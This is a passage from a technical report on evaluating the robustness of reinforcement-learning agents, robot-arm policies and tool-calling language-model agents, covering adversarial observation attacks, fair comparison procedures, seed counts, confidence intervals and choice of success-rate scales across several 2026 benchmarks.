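Mohan and colleagues used three attacks that tailor the perturbation to each agent by calculating how its policy's output depends on each reading. FGSM changes the readings in one step, PGD improves the change over ten steps, and JSMA changes only the two most influential readings. The spacecraft agents had these areas, again relative to each agent's own unperturbed result:

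| Attack | DQN | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.79 | 0.97 | 1.28 |
| PGD | 0.85 | 0.59 | 1.43 |
| JSMA | 0.92 | 0.80 | 1.47 |

SAC looks more robust than DQN under FGSM and less robust under the other two attacks. A real adversary could use whichever attack works best, so the lowest figure for each agent, 0.79 for DQN and 0.59 for SAC, is the most informative. A better attack might lower both further.

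PPO's figures are above 1, but Mohan and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness. PPO had learned the task poorly, with a best training average of 122.5 compared with 273.4 for DQN, and small errors in its observations sometimes happened to help. In the highway task, PPO scored exactly 1.000 in all 21 combinations of attack and filter, as would a policy that took the same action whatever it observed.

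The attacks on DQN and SAC also have different limits, although both use the same values of ε, up to 0.05. For agents with discrete actions, such as DQN, ε limits the change to each reading separately. For SAC, which has continuous actions, ε limits the total change, measured as the square root of the summed squares of the changes to all readings. The spacecraft task has eight readings, so at ε = 0.05 the total change can reach 0.05 × √8, or about 0.14, for DQN but 0.05 for SAC. SAC lost more under PGD despite this smaller limit.

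An attack may also work better against some policies than others. Chen and colleagues' observation attack requires a policy without recurrent memory, but ATLA-SA, which performs best in their tests with perturbed observations, uses recurrent memory on Hopper. The attack on it there must therefore differ somehow, perhaps by holding the memory fixed, and could be weaker.

A shared set of perturbations is the better test of robustness to ordinary variation, because every agent meets the same conditions. The worst-case return over the set is also comparable, even if different agents do worst in different environments. Attacks tailored to each agent are better for estimating what a deliberate attacker could do. For these, the tester should run several attacks with the same search effort against every agent and report the lowest return found for each agent. Reusing an attack computed against one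 agent on the other is a poor substitute, since it targets only the first agent's weaknesses.

### A procedure for a fair comparison

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes standardized frameworks for evaluating robustness in reinforcement learning as still emerging, so testers have to make many of these choices themselves, and they should make them before seeing any results. Suppose a company wants a walking robot for its warehouses and is considering PPO with an added adversary.

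1. Fix the question. The company wants to know whether the adversary raises the return on its own floors. The baseline agent is therefore PPO, and the test uses a shared set of floors.
2. Fix the baseline environment. The most common floor has a friction of 0.7.
3. Fix the range and its weights. Measurements show friction of 0.3 on 10% of the floor area, 0.5 on 30%, 0.7 on 40% and 0.9 on 20%.
4. Fix the anchors. With only one task, plain returns are enough. With several, each task would need one pair of anchors for both agents.
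5. Fix the permitted training information. Both agents may practice on friction from 0.5 to 0.9, so the slipperiest floor tests extrapolation. Both policies get 5 million steps, the same memory and the same number of tuning trials, on floors left out of the test. The tester uses the final checkpoint of each.
6. Run both agents on every floor, and report the full curves with the summary.

The results might look like this:

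| Friction | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1,400 | 3,300 | 3,900 | 3,700 | 3,430 |
| PPO with adversary | 2,600 | 3,400 | 3,700 | 3,500 | 3,460 |

The weighted means are almost equal, but the adversary lowers the score by 200 points on the two floors with the most grip and raises it by 1,200 on the slipperiest one. If the tester had seen these results first and then chosen to weight all four floors equally, the adversary's lead would have grown from 30 points to 225.

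## How much of a measured difference is noise?

In the warehouse example, PPO with the added adversary beat plain PPO by 30 points on the weighted mean. The company had trained only one policy with each method, so training again with different random seeds could easily have reversed the order. Testers need to know how much their results would change if they repeated the whole experiment.

### Episodes, training runs and environments

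Measured returns vary for three main reasons. First, a policy's return varies from episode to episode. Second, the same algorithm produces better policies in some training runs than in others, because each run starts with random network weights and explores at random. Researchers identify a run by its seed, the number that initializes the random-number generator. Third, if the tester draws the altered environments at random, another draw could be easier or harder.

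*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes an agent from the algorithm that produces agents, and compares them to a single rat and its subspecies. Sending one rat through a maze a thousand times measures that rat precisely, but doesn't show how much other rats differ from it.

Suppose a tester trains n policies and runs each for m episodes in each of k randomly drawn environments. Then, roughly,

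```
variance of the mean return = σ_T²/n + σ_E²/k + σ_W²/(n × k × m)
```

where σ_T is the standard deviation between training runs, σ_E between environments, and σ_W between episodes of one policy in one environment. (This leaves out the extra variation that arises when different policies find different environments hard.) With made-up values of 400, 500 and 600, the standard errors are:

| Training runs | Environments | Episodes in each | Total episodes | Standard error |
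|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 430 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 1,000 | 240 |
| 5 | 40 | 5 | 1,000 | 196 |
| 20 | 40 | 5 | 4,000 | 120 |

The design with a single training run uses the most episodes and has the largest error. A tester using this design would not notice, because the error estimated from variation between episodes alone is only 6 points. Fixing the environments in advance removes the σ_E term, but the result then applies only to those environments.

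Running one policy for many episodes gives the right evidence to someone who will use that policy, such as a company buying a finished policy from a vendor. *CORE-RL* (2026) runs each policy for 10,000 episodes per perturbation setting and calculates a lower bound on its average score at a chosen confidence level. That bound may not hold for the next policy the vendor trains.

Lower confidence bounds on the mean return need many episodes if they assume little about the returns. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares three such bounds. The simplest, Hoeffding's, uses only the range of possible returns. If returns lie between 0 and 4,000, its 95% lower bound is 1,095 points below the measured mean after 20 episodes and 49 points below it after 10,000. A bound that also uses the observed variance tended to be the tightest with many episodes.

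### How many training runs are enough?

In 2021, researchers typically trained an algorithm three to ten times per task. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew smaller sets from these runs to see how much published results could have varied. Even with 100 runs in each set, the median scores of two sets from the same algorithm could differ by 20%.

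One recommended summary of scores across runs is the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. It needs fewer runs than the median to detect an improvement. In a robustness study, however, the lowest quarter may contain the runs that produced fragile policies. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, use the plain mean, partly to include these low scores.

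More recent results are also evidence against using very few seeds. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, trained every baseline algorithm with 20 seeds on eight tasks. The 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On the hardest tasks it was still about ±30% with 20 seeds, because training occasionally failed. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, but only because the first runs happened to give similar results.

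A tester can estimate the required number in advance. *What Broke & Why* (2026) does this for post-training, where reinforcement learning refines an already trained model. Its figures match the standard formula for a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ:

```
seeds per algorithm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²
```

If the standard deviation σ between runs is 5 points, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per algorithm, a 3-point gain takes 44, and a 2-point gain takes 99. Testers have to measure σ for their own task, preferably under the perturbation, where returns may vary more.

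Comparing two agents' drops in reward can take even more runs than measuring one drop, because it involves four estimated means instead of two. If all four have independent errors of the same size, the variance doubles, and so does the number of seeds needed for the same precision.

### The error in retention

Retention is the ratio of two estimated means, so errors in both affect it. Write J0 for the baseline return, r for the true retention, and e1 and e0 for the errors in the perturbed and baseline means. If e0 is small compared with J0, the error in retention is approximately (e1 − r × e0) / J0, which gives

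```
variance of retention = (s1² + r² s0² − 2r × s01) / J0²
```

Here s1² and s0² are the variances of the perturbed and baseline mean estimates, and s01 is their covariance, which is positive when the two errors tend to go in the same direction. The table uses standard errors of s0 = 150 and s1 = 200 for two made-up agents, both with a true retention of 80%:

| Baseline return | Perturbed return | Standard error, independent errors | Standard error, correlation of 0.8 |
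|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 2,400 | 7.8 points | 4.2 points |
| 300 | 240 | 78 points | 42 points |

For the same error in the returns, dividing by a baseline ten times smaller makes the error in retention ten times larger. At a baseline of 300, the approximation is no longer reliable, because the error in the baseline is half the baseline. However, a weak agent's returns may vary less, and if its errors were ten times smaller too, its retention would be as precise as the strong agent's.

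The covariance is usually positive when a tester runs the same policies in both environments, because a policy from a good training run tends to do well in both. Using the same evaluation seeds, as Chen and colleagues do, can increase it further by giving both tests the same starting positions. The tester has to keep each policy's two returns together to benefit from the pairing. Treating two separately published error bars as independent would overstate the error, giving 7.8 points instead of 4.2 in the table.

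Testers can also pair two algorithms' runs by seed. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) trained every variant of its method on the same 50 seeds, subtracted the returns seed by seed, and averaged the differences. This reduces the error only if the returns of runs with the same seed stay correlated, and runs of two very different algorithms may diverge after a few updates. Pairing also doesn't remove the need for many seeds. As Agarwal and colleagues point out, results on fixed seeds don't show whether an algorithm would do well on others, and the chosen seeds may favor one algorithm.

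### The bias of an estimated worst case

More episodes and seeds make an average more precise, but noise also biases the estimated worst case downward, because the lowest of several noisy estimates is often low partly by chance.

Suppose an agent's true return is 2,000 in each of 20 environments, and the estimates have independent normal errors with standard error s. The lowest estimate will then lie about 1.87s below 2,000 on average. The table gives this bias for a precisely measured agent and a noisier one:

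| Environments tested | Bias in units of s | Bias if s = 50 | Bias if s = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1.16 | −58 | −174 |
| 20 | −1.87 | −93 | −280 |
| 100 | −2.51 | −125 | −376 |

With 20 environments, the noisier agent's measured worst case is 187 points lower than the other's, even though both agents have a true average return of 2,000 in every environment. Adding environments lowers both measured worst cases, even if the agents don't change. Two papers that test the same agent on grids of different sizes will therefore tend to report different worst cases.

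This is the least favorable case. If one environment is much harder than all the others, it will nearly always have the lowest estimate, and the bias will be close to zero. Errors that are the same in every environment don't add to the bias either. For example, if all the policies come from slightly unlucky training runs, every estimate may fall by the same amount. Averages over the worst few environments have a similar but smaller bias.

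The remedy is to choose the worst environment using one sample and estimate its return using another. For a single policy, the tester can split the episodes. For an algorithm, the tester should split the training runs, because using the same policies in both halves would make the errors in the two halves related. In the example, the estimate from the second sample averages 2,000 for both agents.

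Splitting leaves less data in each half, and the first half may pick an environment that isn't really the worst, in which case the estimate is too high on average. The true worst case on the grid therefore lies between the average results of the two methods, and a cautious tester can report both.

The result also depends on whether we average over training runs before or after taking the worst case. Suppose one run produces a policy that earns a reward of 3,000 on dry floors and zero on wet ones, and another run produces the reverse. The two policies average 1,500 on each floor, so the worst average is 1,500. But each policy's own worst case is zero, which is the relevant figure for a user who will receive only one of them.

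### Confidence intervals in RobustRLlib

Chen and colleagues train each method five times in their main test and run each policy for 20 episodes per condition. The humanoid test uses three training runs and 128 episodes. For the gains of each family of methods, they calculate 95% intervals with a stratified bootstrap, which imitates repeating the experiment by resampling its results:

1. Average each training run's 20 episodes in each condition.
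2. For each method and task, draw five of the five runs with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Use the same draw for every perturbation of that task.
3. Recalculate the family's gain.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the gains.

"Stratified" means that the draws are made separately within each method and task. Chen and colleagues also resample robust methods and their base learners independently, because the two come from separate runs.

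Two of the five paired gains have intervals that include zero, −2.7 to 2.1 for the offline method that changes the data and −0.3 to 4.9 for the generative models. The generative models may still help, since their interval includes gains of nearly 5 points. All five pooled gains have intervals above zero, but those gains also reflect the strength of the base learners.

The paired gain for offline methods that change the learning rule has an interval of 0.8 to 6.4, which overstates its certainty because it isn't corrected for multiple comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends this correction because testing many methods makes at least one false gain more likely. If the errors are roughly normal, a standard correction for five families would make each interval about 31% wider. The interval for these offline methods would then just include zero, while the intervals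 for the two online families would stay well above it.

Five runs may also be too few for the bootstrap, which can't generate outcomes more extreme than the ones it resamples. In tests on 26 games, Agarwal and colleagues found that its intervals were reliable with ten runs per game but too narrow with three. Jordan and colleagues tested more strictly, requiring the intervals for all eight of their algorithms to be correct at once, and concluded that this takes at least 100 seeds per algorithm and task.

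These intervals measure only variation between training runs. Chen and colleagues don't resample the tasks or perturbation settings, so the intervals don't show how much the gains would change on other tasks or under other perturbations.

### A lower bound that measures spread

A different quantity with a confusingly similar name comes from Flageat, Lim and Cully (2024), in *Beyond Expected Return*. Their lower confidence bound penalizes a policy whose returns vary from episode to episode:

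```
LCB = mean return − α × MAD
```

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the returns from their own median, and the user chooses α. Running more episodes narrows a confidence interval but doesn't shrink this penalty, because an erratic policy's returns stay spread out.

The choice of α can reverse a ranking. On Ant with random starting states, the standard algorithm SAC averaged 7,269, compared with 5,306 for an evolution strategy, which improves a policy by trying random changes to its parameters. With α = 2,000, the evolution strategy scored 4,627 and SAC scored 3,646. But SAC's median deviation was only 1.7 points, compared with 0.3 for the evolution strategy. A user would prefer the evolution strategy only if they considered one extra point of deviation as bad as losing more than 1,300 points of return.

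The median deviation can also miss rare failures. Flageat and colleagues motivate their measure with a robot that cooks an excellent breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs otherwise. If all the good breakfasts earn the same return, the median deviation is zero, because more than half of the returns equal the median. For a walker that occasionally falls, a CVaR over episodes is more informative.

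### Uncertainty of a ranking or a crossing point

Testers can bootstrap a ranking in the same way as a gain. In each repetition, they resample the training runs of every agent, recalculate the chosen measure and record the order. They might then report that agent B came first in 70% of the repetitions, which shows that the order is very uncertain. When Agarwal and colleagues did this for nine algorithms on six simulated control tasks, most did not consistently rank above the algorithms they were reported to improve on.

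Jordan and colleagues count how many algorithms have intervals that overlap with the leader's, since any of them might be the best. This count is easy to read but cautious, because two intervals can overlap even when the interval for their difference excludes zero. For example, two independent means of 2,000 and 2,150, each with a margin of 100, have overlapping intervals, but the interval for their difference runs from about 9 to 291. To compare two particular agents, the tester should calculate the interval for the difference.

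The uncertainty of a crossing point depends on how steeply the curves cross:

```
standard error of the crossing point =
    standard error of the difference in return there
    / slope of that difference
```

For agents A and B from the earlier section on summary measures, A's lead falls from 500 at magnitude 0.2 to −700 at 0.3, a drop of 12,000 points per unit of magnitude. If the difference has a standard error of 150 points near the crossing, the crossing point has a standard error of 150/12,000 = 0.0125, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.27. If the slope were 1,000, the standard error would be 0.15, and the crossing could lie almost anywhere in the tested range. The same calculation works for tolerance, with the slope of the agent's own curve in place of the slope of the difference.

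A bootstrap still relies on the curves being straight near the crossing unless the tester has measured enough points there. With measurements only at 0.2 and 0.3, every repetition interpolates along a straight line, and the bootstrap interval omits the error this causes. The tester should measure at more perturbation magnitudes around the estimated crossing and report how often the resampled curves don't cross or cross more than once.

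## How do the measures behave when the outcome is success or failure?

A walker's return can take thousands of values, but a robot arm's attempt to put a bowl on a plate can only succeed or fail. Testers usually score such an arm by its success rate, the share of episodes in which it completes the task. They score language-model agents, which call software tools to do office work or programming, the same way. Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, explains that success in this kind of work depends on the end-to-end outcome, not on whether the agent's answers sound plausible.

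If an episode's return is 1 when the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise, the expected return J(π, δ) is the probability of success, so all the earlier measures apply. Zero also has a fixed meaning on this scale, that the agent never succeeds, so the relative drop does not depend on an arbitrary constant added to the reward.

Someone still has to define success, and the definition usually includes a time limit. If a perturbation slows a robot arm so that it finishes its task in 50 seconds instead of 30, its success rate stays the same under a 60-second limit but falls to zero under a 40-second limit.

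### One fall on four scales

A success rate also has a ceiling of 100%, and an agent near the ceiling has few failures to begin with. This gives testers a choice of scales. Take two new made-up agents. A perturbation reduces A's success rate from 95% to 76% and B's from 40% to 24%:

| Scale | Question it answers | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in percentage points | How many more of every 100 attempts fail? | 19 | 16 |
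| Relative drop | What share of its successes does the agent lose? | 20% | 40% |
| Failure ratio | How many times as often does the agent fail? | 4.8 | 1.27 |
| Fall in log-odds | How much harder did the attempts become, if the same extra difficulty costs fewer points near 0% and 100%? | 1.79 | 0.75 |

B looks more robust on three of the scales and A on the other one, the relative drop.

The fall in percentage points suits a user who runs a fixed number of attempts and loses the same amount with every failure. A user who needs a fixed number of successes should look at the relative drop, because it determines how many more attempts are needed: 1.25 times as many for A and 1.67 times as many for B. The failure ratio matters to whoever cleans up after failures, since A now fails 4.8 times as often. But this ratio can make weak agents look more robust than they are. B already failed 60% of the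 time before the perturbation, so it can't fail more than 1.67 times as often, however bad the perturbation is.

The odds of success are the number of successes per failure. A's odds fall from 19 to 3.17, a factor of 6, so its log-odds fall by 1.79, the natural logarithm of 6. B's odds fall by a factor of 2.1. If A's odds had fallen by that factor, A would still succeed 90% of the time. Log-odds have no finite value at 0% or 100%, so a tester can't use them for an agent that fails every time.

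The four scales are closely related. With p0 for the success rate in the baseline environment and p1 for the rate under the perturbation:

```
fall in points              = p0 − p1
−ln(1 − relative drop)      = ln(p0) − ln(p1)
ln(failure ratio)           = ln(1 − p1) − ln(1 − p0)
fall in log-odds            = −ln(1 − relative drop) + ln(failure ratio)
```

A's log-odds fall by 1.79, of which 0.22 comes from the lost successes and 1.57 from the extra failures. B's log-odds fall by 0.75, of which 0.51 comes from the lost successes and 0.24 from the extra failures.

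Each line takes a quantity that rises with the success rate and subtracts its perturbed value from its baseline value. An agent with the higher success rate in the baseline environment and the lower one under the perturbation has therefore lost more on every scale. The scales can disagree only when the same agent has the higher success rate in both environments, as A does here.

The fair scale for comparing two agents depends on how the perturbation works. If it makes a random half of the tasks impossible, A's success rate falls from 95% to 47.5% and B's from 40% to 20%. Both lose half of their successes and neither has coped better, but A loses more than twice as many percentage points and about three times as much in log-odds. If a perturbation instead doubles the chance of an error at each step, and errors are rare, every agent fails about twice as often, and the failure ratio is the scale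 that shows an equal response.

The failure ratio is also the hardest of the four to measure for a good agent, because it divides by a small number of failures. With 100 episodes in each environment, A's ratio of 4.8 has a 95% interval from about 1.9 to 12.

### Robot policies under static and runtime shifts

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests 17 policies for a simulated tabletop robot arm. It sets aside eight tasks for testing from LIBERO, a widely used set of tasks on which many policies now succeed almost every time. It adds 22 static shifts, which are in place before the arm moves, such as a new starting place for the bowl or a different camera angle. It also adds 20 runtime shifts, which begin partway through the task, such as the bowl moving while the arm is reaching for it or a camera no longer sending images.

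Success rates fell by 26.5 points on average under the runtime shifts. The table shows five of the policies, with the last three columns calculated from the published rates:

| Policy | Baseline | Runtime shifts | Fall in points | Relative drop | Failure ratio | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 81.8% | 16.7 | 17% | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 70.1% | 27.6 | 28% | 13.6 | 2.9 |
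| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 64.6% | 32.5 | 33% | 12.2 | 2.9 |
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 73.8% | 19.5 | 21% | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| OpenVLA | 64.6% | 36.4% | 28.2 | 44% | 1.8 | 1.2 |

FastWAM succeeds more often than π0.5 in the baseline environment but less often under the runtime shifts, so its success rate falls more on all four scales. The ranking reverses mainly because of shifts that move objects or block the arm's path, where π0.5 succeeds 60.5% of the time and FastWAM 43.6%. FastWAM still leads in three of the benchmark's six categories, including the one that covers camera movement, camera failure and lighting.

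How robust a policy looks can depend heavily on the choice of scale, as OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT show. Under the runtime shifts, OpenVLA loses fewer points than OpenVLA-OFT but a larger share of its successes. By the failure ratio, OpenVLA is far more robust than OpenVLA-OFT, and even than LingBot-VA, the best of all 17 policies both with and without the shifts. Yet OpenVLA-OFT succeeds exactly as often under the shifts as OpenVLA does without them, so OpenVLA's robustness by this measure is no reason to choose it over OpenVLA-OFT.

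The scales agree when baselines are nearly equal. One version of OpenVLA-OFT, which had extra training on data from an earlier benchmark of static shifts, has a baseline success rate of 92.1%, compared with 92.5% for a similar version without that data. Under the new static shifts they score 59.2% and 59.3%, so the extra training made almost no difference here on any scale.

The success rate depends on when a shift happens as well as on its kind. LingBot-VA succeeded 56.7% of the time when the container it had to reach was in a new place from the start, but only 29.2% when the container moved during the task. The pattern reversed for camera changes, with 6.3% success when the camera was changed from the start and 60.8% when it changed during the task. Some of the changes made during the task are temporary, which may explain part of this difference.

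### Language models that call tools

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, tested 21 language models on 199 requests. For each request, a model has to choose the right software tool and give it the right inputs. They sort their 22 perturbation types by point of entry, much like the table for the walker at the start of this report, although "reward" has a different meaning here:

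| Point of entry | Example | Average fall in points |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Typing errors in the request | Under 5 |
| Action | A second tool with the same name and the wrong inputs | 10 to 20 |
| Reward | A name that makes an expensive tool sound cheap | About 40 |
| Transition | The first tool call returns an error | About 30 |

The measure is how many percentage points each model's success rate falls from its own unperturbed score. Zhou and colleagues sometimes write these falls with a percent sign, which readers could mistake for a relative drop. The models averaged about 66% without perturbations, so a fall of 40 points means losing roughly three fifths of their successes.

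The absolute and relative drops can also rank models differently. Under the reward perturbations, the small model Llama-3.2-3B falls 37.2 points, from 51.8% to 14.6%, and the larger LoopTool-32B falls 50.9 points, from 77.9% to 27.0%. Llama loses fewer points but a larger share of its original score, 72% compared with 65%. LoopTool still gets almost twice as many of the perturbed requests right as Llama.

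A fall in points should compare the same tasks with and without the perturbation, but here the tasks partly differ. The unperturbed score covers all 199 requests, while the scores under the action and reward perturbations leave out 51 requests from a source that those perturbations don't apply to. Suppose a model gets 40% of those 51 requests right and 75% of the rest. Its unperturbed score is 66%, so a perturbation that has no effect would appear to raise its score by 9 points. Zhou and colleagues report a very small gain under the action perturbations for one large model, MUA-RL-32B, and suggest that the extra tools helped it choose. The difference between the two sets of requests could also produce such a gain.

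Scores under the transition perturbations depend on the definition of success. The model's first call always fails, and the model succeeds if it then calls the correct tool again. Retrying is sensible after a timeout. After an invalid-login error, a model that stops and tells the user may be doing the right thing, but it scores zero.

#### Training on the perturbations

Zhou and colleagues also trained agents with domain randomization. They took an existing recipe for a small model and replaced its 4,000 ordinary training samples with perturbed ones drawn from 16 of the 22 perturbation types. They left out the transition errors, which occur only while a tool is running.

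| Training data | Unperturbed | Fall under reward perturbations | Fall under transition errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary samples | 63.8% | 45.0 points | 31.5 points |
| Perturbed samples | 64.3% | 33.1 points | 23.1 points |

Both agents start from nearly the same score, so the choice of scale hardly affects the comparison, but what they trained on does. The randomized agent trained on the same types of reward perturbation as in the test, so its gain of about 12 points doesn't show that it would cope with new types. In a further experiment, training only on observation and action perturbations raised accuracy under reward perturbations from 18.8% to 23.0%, and including reward perturbations raised it to 30.3%. Roughly a third of the improvement therefore came without training on reward perturbations.

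The gain under transition errors is better evidence of general robustness, since neither agent had trained on such errors. The randomized agent gave up less often after an error, but it also made wrong second calls, and its remaining fall of 23 points is large.

### Scores that differ in kind

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) avoids mismatched tasks by pairing every ordinary episode with perturbed versions of the same task. Each perturbation changes one of four things the agent relies on: the user's request, the written procedure, the earlier conversation or the description of the tools. It removes something necessary, adds something irrelevant or introduces an error, which gives 12 kinds of perturbation. Ten models each attempt 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, once without a perturbation and once with each kind.

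The benchmarks score their tasks differently. APEX-Agents, which contains work from banking, consulting and law, gives partial credit for a partly correct result. Toolathlon, which involves long sequences of tool calls, records only success or failure. The average over the ten models was:

| Benchmark | Unperturbed score | Perturbed score | Fall in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | 70.3 | 55.0 | 15.3 | 21.8% |
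| Toolathlon | 25.0 | 18.4 | 6.6 | 26.4% |

Models lose more points on APEX-Agents but a larger share of their unperturbed score on Toolathlon. Xu and colleagues use only the relative drop to compare benchmarks, because partial credit and success rates are on different scales. They also want to keep models with low unperturbed scores from looking robust only because they have few points to lose.

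The same change in behavior can produce very different relative drops in reward, depending on whether a benchmark gives partial credit or only grades success and failure. Suppose an agent's work is 80% correct on every task, and 60% correct under a perturbation. With partial credit, its relative drop is 25%. If the grader instead passes any work that is at least 70% correct, the agent goes from passing every task to passing none, a relative drop of 100%.

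Relative drops on Toolathlon are also very noisy, because the unperturbed scores are low and come from only 25 episodes. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Max both score 7.1% under perturbation. GLM-5.2 completed four of the 25 unperturbed tasks and Qwen3.8-Max completed three, so their relative drops are 55.6% and 40.8%. Completing one more unperturbed task therefore makes GLM-5.2 look less robust by 15 percentage points. Each perturbed score comes from 300 episodes, so adding unperturbed runs would be the most efficient way to make these ratios more precise.

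Toolathlon has 79 tasks, but Xu and colleagues report only the 25 for which the unperturbed run and all 12 perturbed runs finished within their computing budget. The comparison is fair within those 25 because every run covers the same tasks. But in a closer study of one model, they found that perturbations occasionally sent it into long loops that used a lot of compute. If such loops also kept some tasks from finishing, the selection would have excluded some of the tasks that perturbations harmed most. The result may therefore not hold for the other 54 tasks.

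### Perturbations without a magnitude

Some perturbations have no clear size, unlike a 10% or 40% change in gravity. A tool call either fails or doesn't, and there is no obvious distance between an instruction and a reworded version of it. For these perturbations, testers can't draw a degradation curve or report a tolerance. They choose a list of perturbation types instead of a range, and they need to justify the list just as they would a range.

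Zhou and colleagues link every type on their list to a bug report from software in use or to an earlier study. In one of the reports, a program froze because two servers offered tools with the same name. This is good evidence that a problem occurs, but not of how often. For a perturbation that is either present or absent, its frequency q does much of the work that magnitude does elsewhere:

```
success rate in use = (1 − q) × unperturbed rate + q × perturbed rate
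```

The success rate of the agent trained on ordinary samples falls from 63.8% to 32.3% when its first tool call always fails. Its overall success rate is about 63.2% if the first call fails in 2% of requests and 57.5% if it fails in 20%. A user can measure this fraction, q, from ordinary server logs.

Xu and colleagues found that the size of an edit doesn't predict how much it lowers success. They made 67 edits to tool descriptions for one model. Rewriting a description, the smallest kind of edit, lowered success by 21.1 points, while removing a whole tool lowered it by 5.3. They explain that a false description causes no error message, so the agent has no sign that anything is wrong. Each kind of edit was represented by between 6 and 23 edits on different tasks, so the exact order is uncertain.

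For reworded instructions, a tester can sample many wordings and treat each as a separate environment. An average over ten wordings estimates the average over all the wordings the same method would produce. A worst case is harder to interpret because it depends on how many wordings the tester tries. An agent that handles 90% of possible wordings has only a 35% chance of handling ten random ones without a failure.

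A perturbation without a magnitude can also make the task impossible, and testers can't fix that by choosing a milder setting. Xu and colleagues therefore have a second language model check that each perturbed task keeps its goal and still has a solution. When a perturbation removes necessary information, a simulated user supplies it if the agent asks. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* describes six rounds of review in which reviewers watched recordings of every altered task and corrected or removed those that didn't work.

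#### The list and its weights

An average over a list depends on how many entries each kind of problem has. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* averages over the individual static shifts, and eight of the 22 concern the position, size or accessibility of objects, while only one concerns the timing of actions. That one shift defeats most policies. MolmoAct2 never succeeds under it, and LingBot-VA succeeds 86.7% of the time. The weight it receives decides which of the two comes first:

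| Average over static shifts | MolmoAct2 | LingBot-VA |
|---|---|---|
| Published average, equal weight for each shift in each group of tasks | 71.2% | 68.7% |
| Equal weight for each of the six categories | 65.6% | 76.0% |

Neither weighting is right in general. Weighting every shift equally gives more influence to kinds of problem that the designers divided into many entries, while weighting every category equally lets a single shift count for a sixth of the result.

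Models with nearly equal averages can also differ widely on individual types of perturbation. On Zhou and colleagues' list, Qwen3-14B averages 52.9% over all perturbed requests and Qwen3-32B averages 52.4%. The smaller model scores higher with tool errors, at 49.9% compared with 37.7%, and the larger one scores higher with misleading descriptions, at 38.8% compared with 28.5%. A company whose tools often time out should choose the smaller model, and one with hundreds of badly described tools should choose the larger. Publishing the score for each type lets both companies apply their own weights.

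An average gain also needs to be broken down by kind of shift. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, extra training on five kinds of shift raised π0.5's average success rate on new tasks from 47.9% to 70.1%. The gain was 76.5 points for obstacles in the arm's path but averaged less than 9 for the other four kinds, so the training would have looked far less useful if obstacles had been left out.

Results from single perturbations may also be a poor guide to results from combinations. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, OpenVLA-OFT succeeds 69.6% of the time when a static shift changes the fit between an object and its container, and 94.2% of the time when one changes an object's color. If the two shifts caused failures independently, it would succeed about 66% of the time with both, but it succeeds only 12.5% of the time. Four other policies score between 9.2% and 12.9% with both. All five policies succeed close to one time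 in eight on a set of eight tasks, which suggests that the combination may have made most of the tasks nearly impossible. A tester would have to find a policy that can complete those tasks, or demonstrate a solution by hand, before attributing the loss to the agents.
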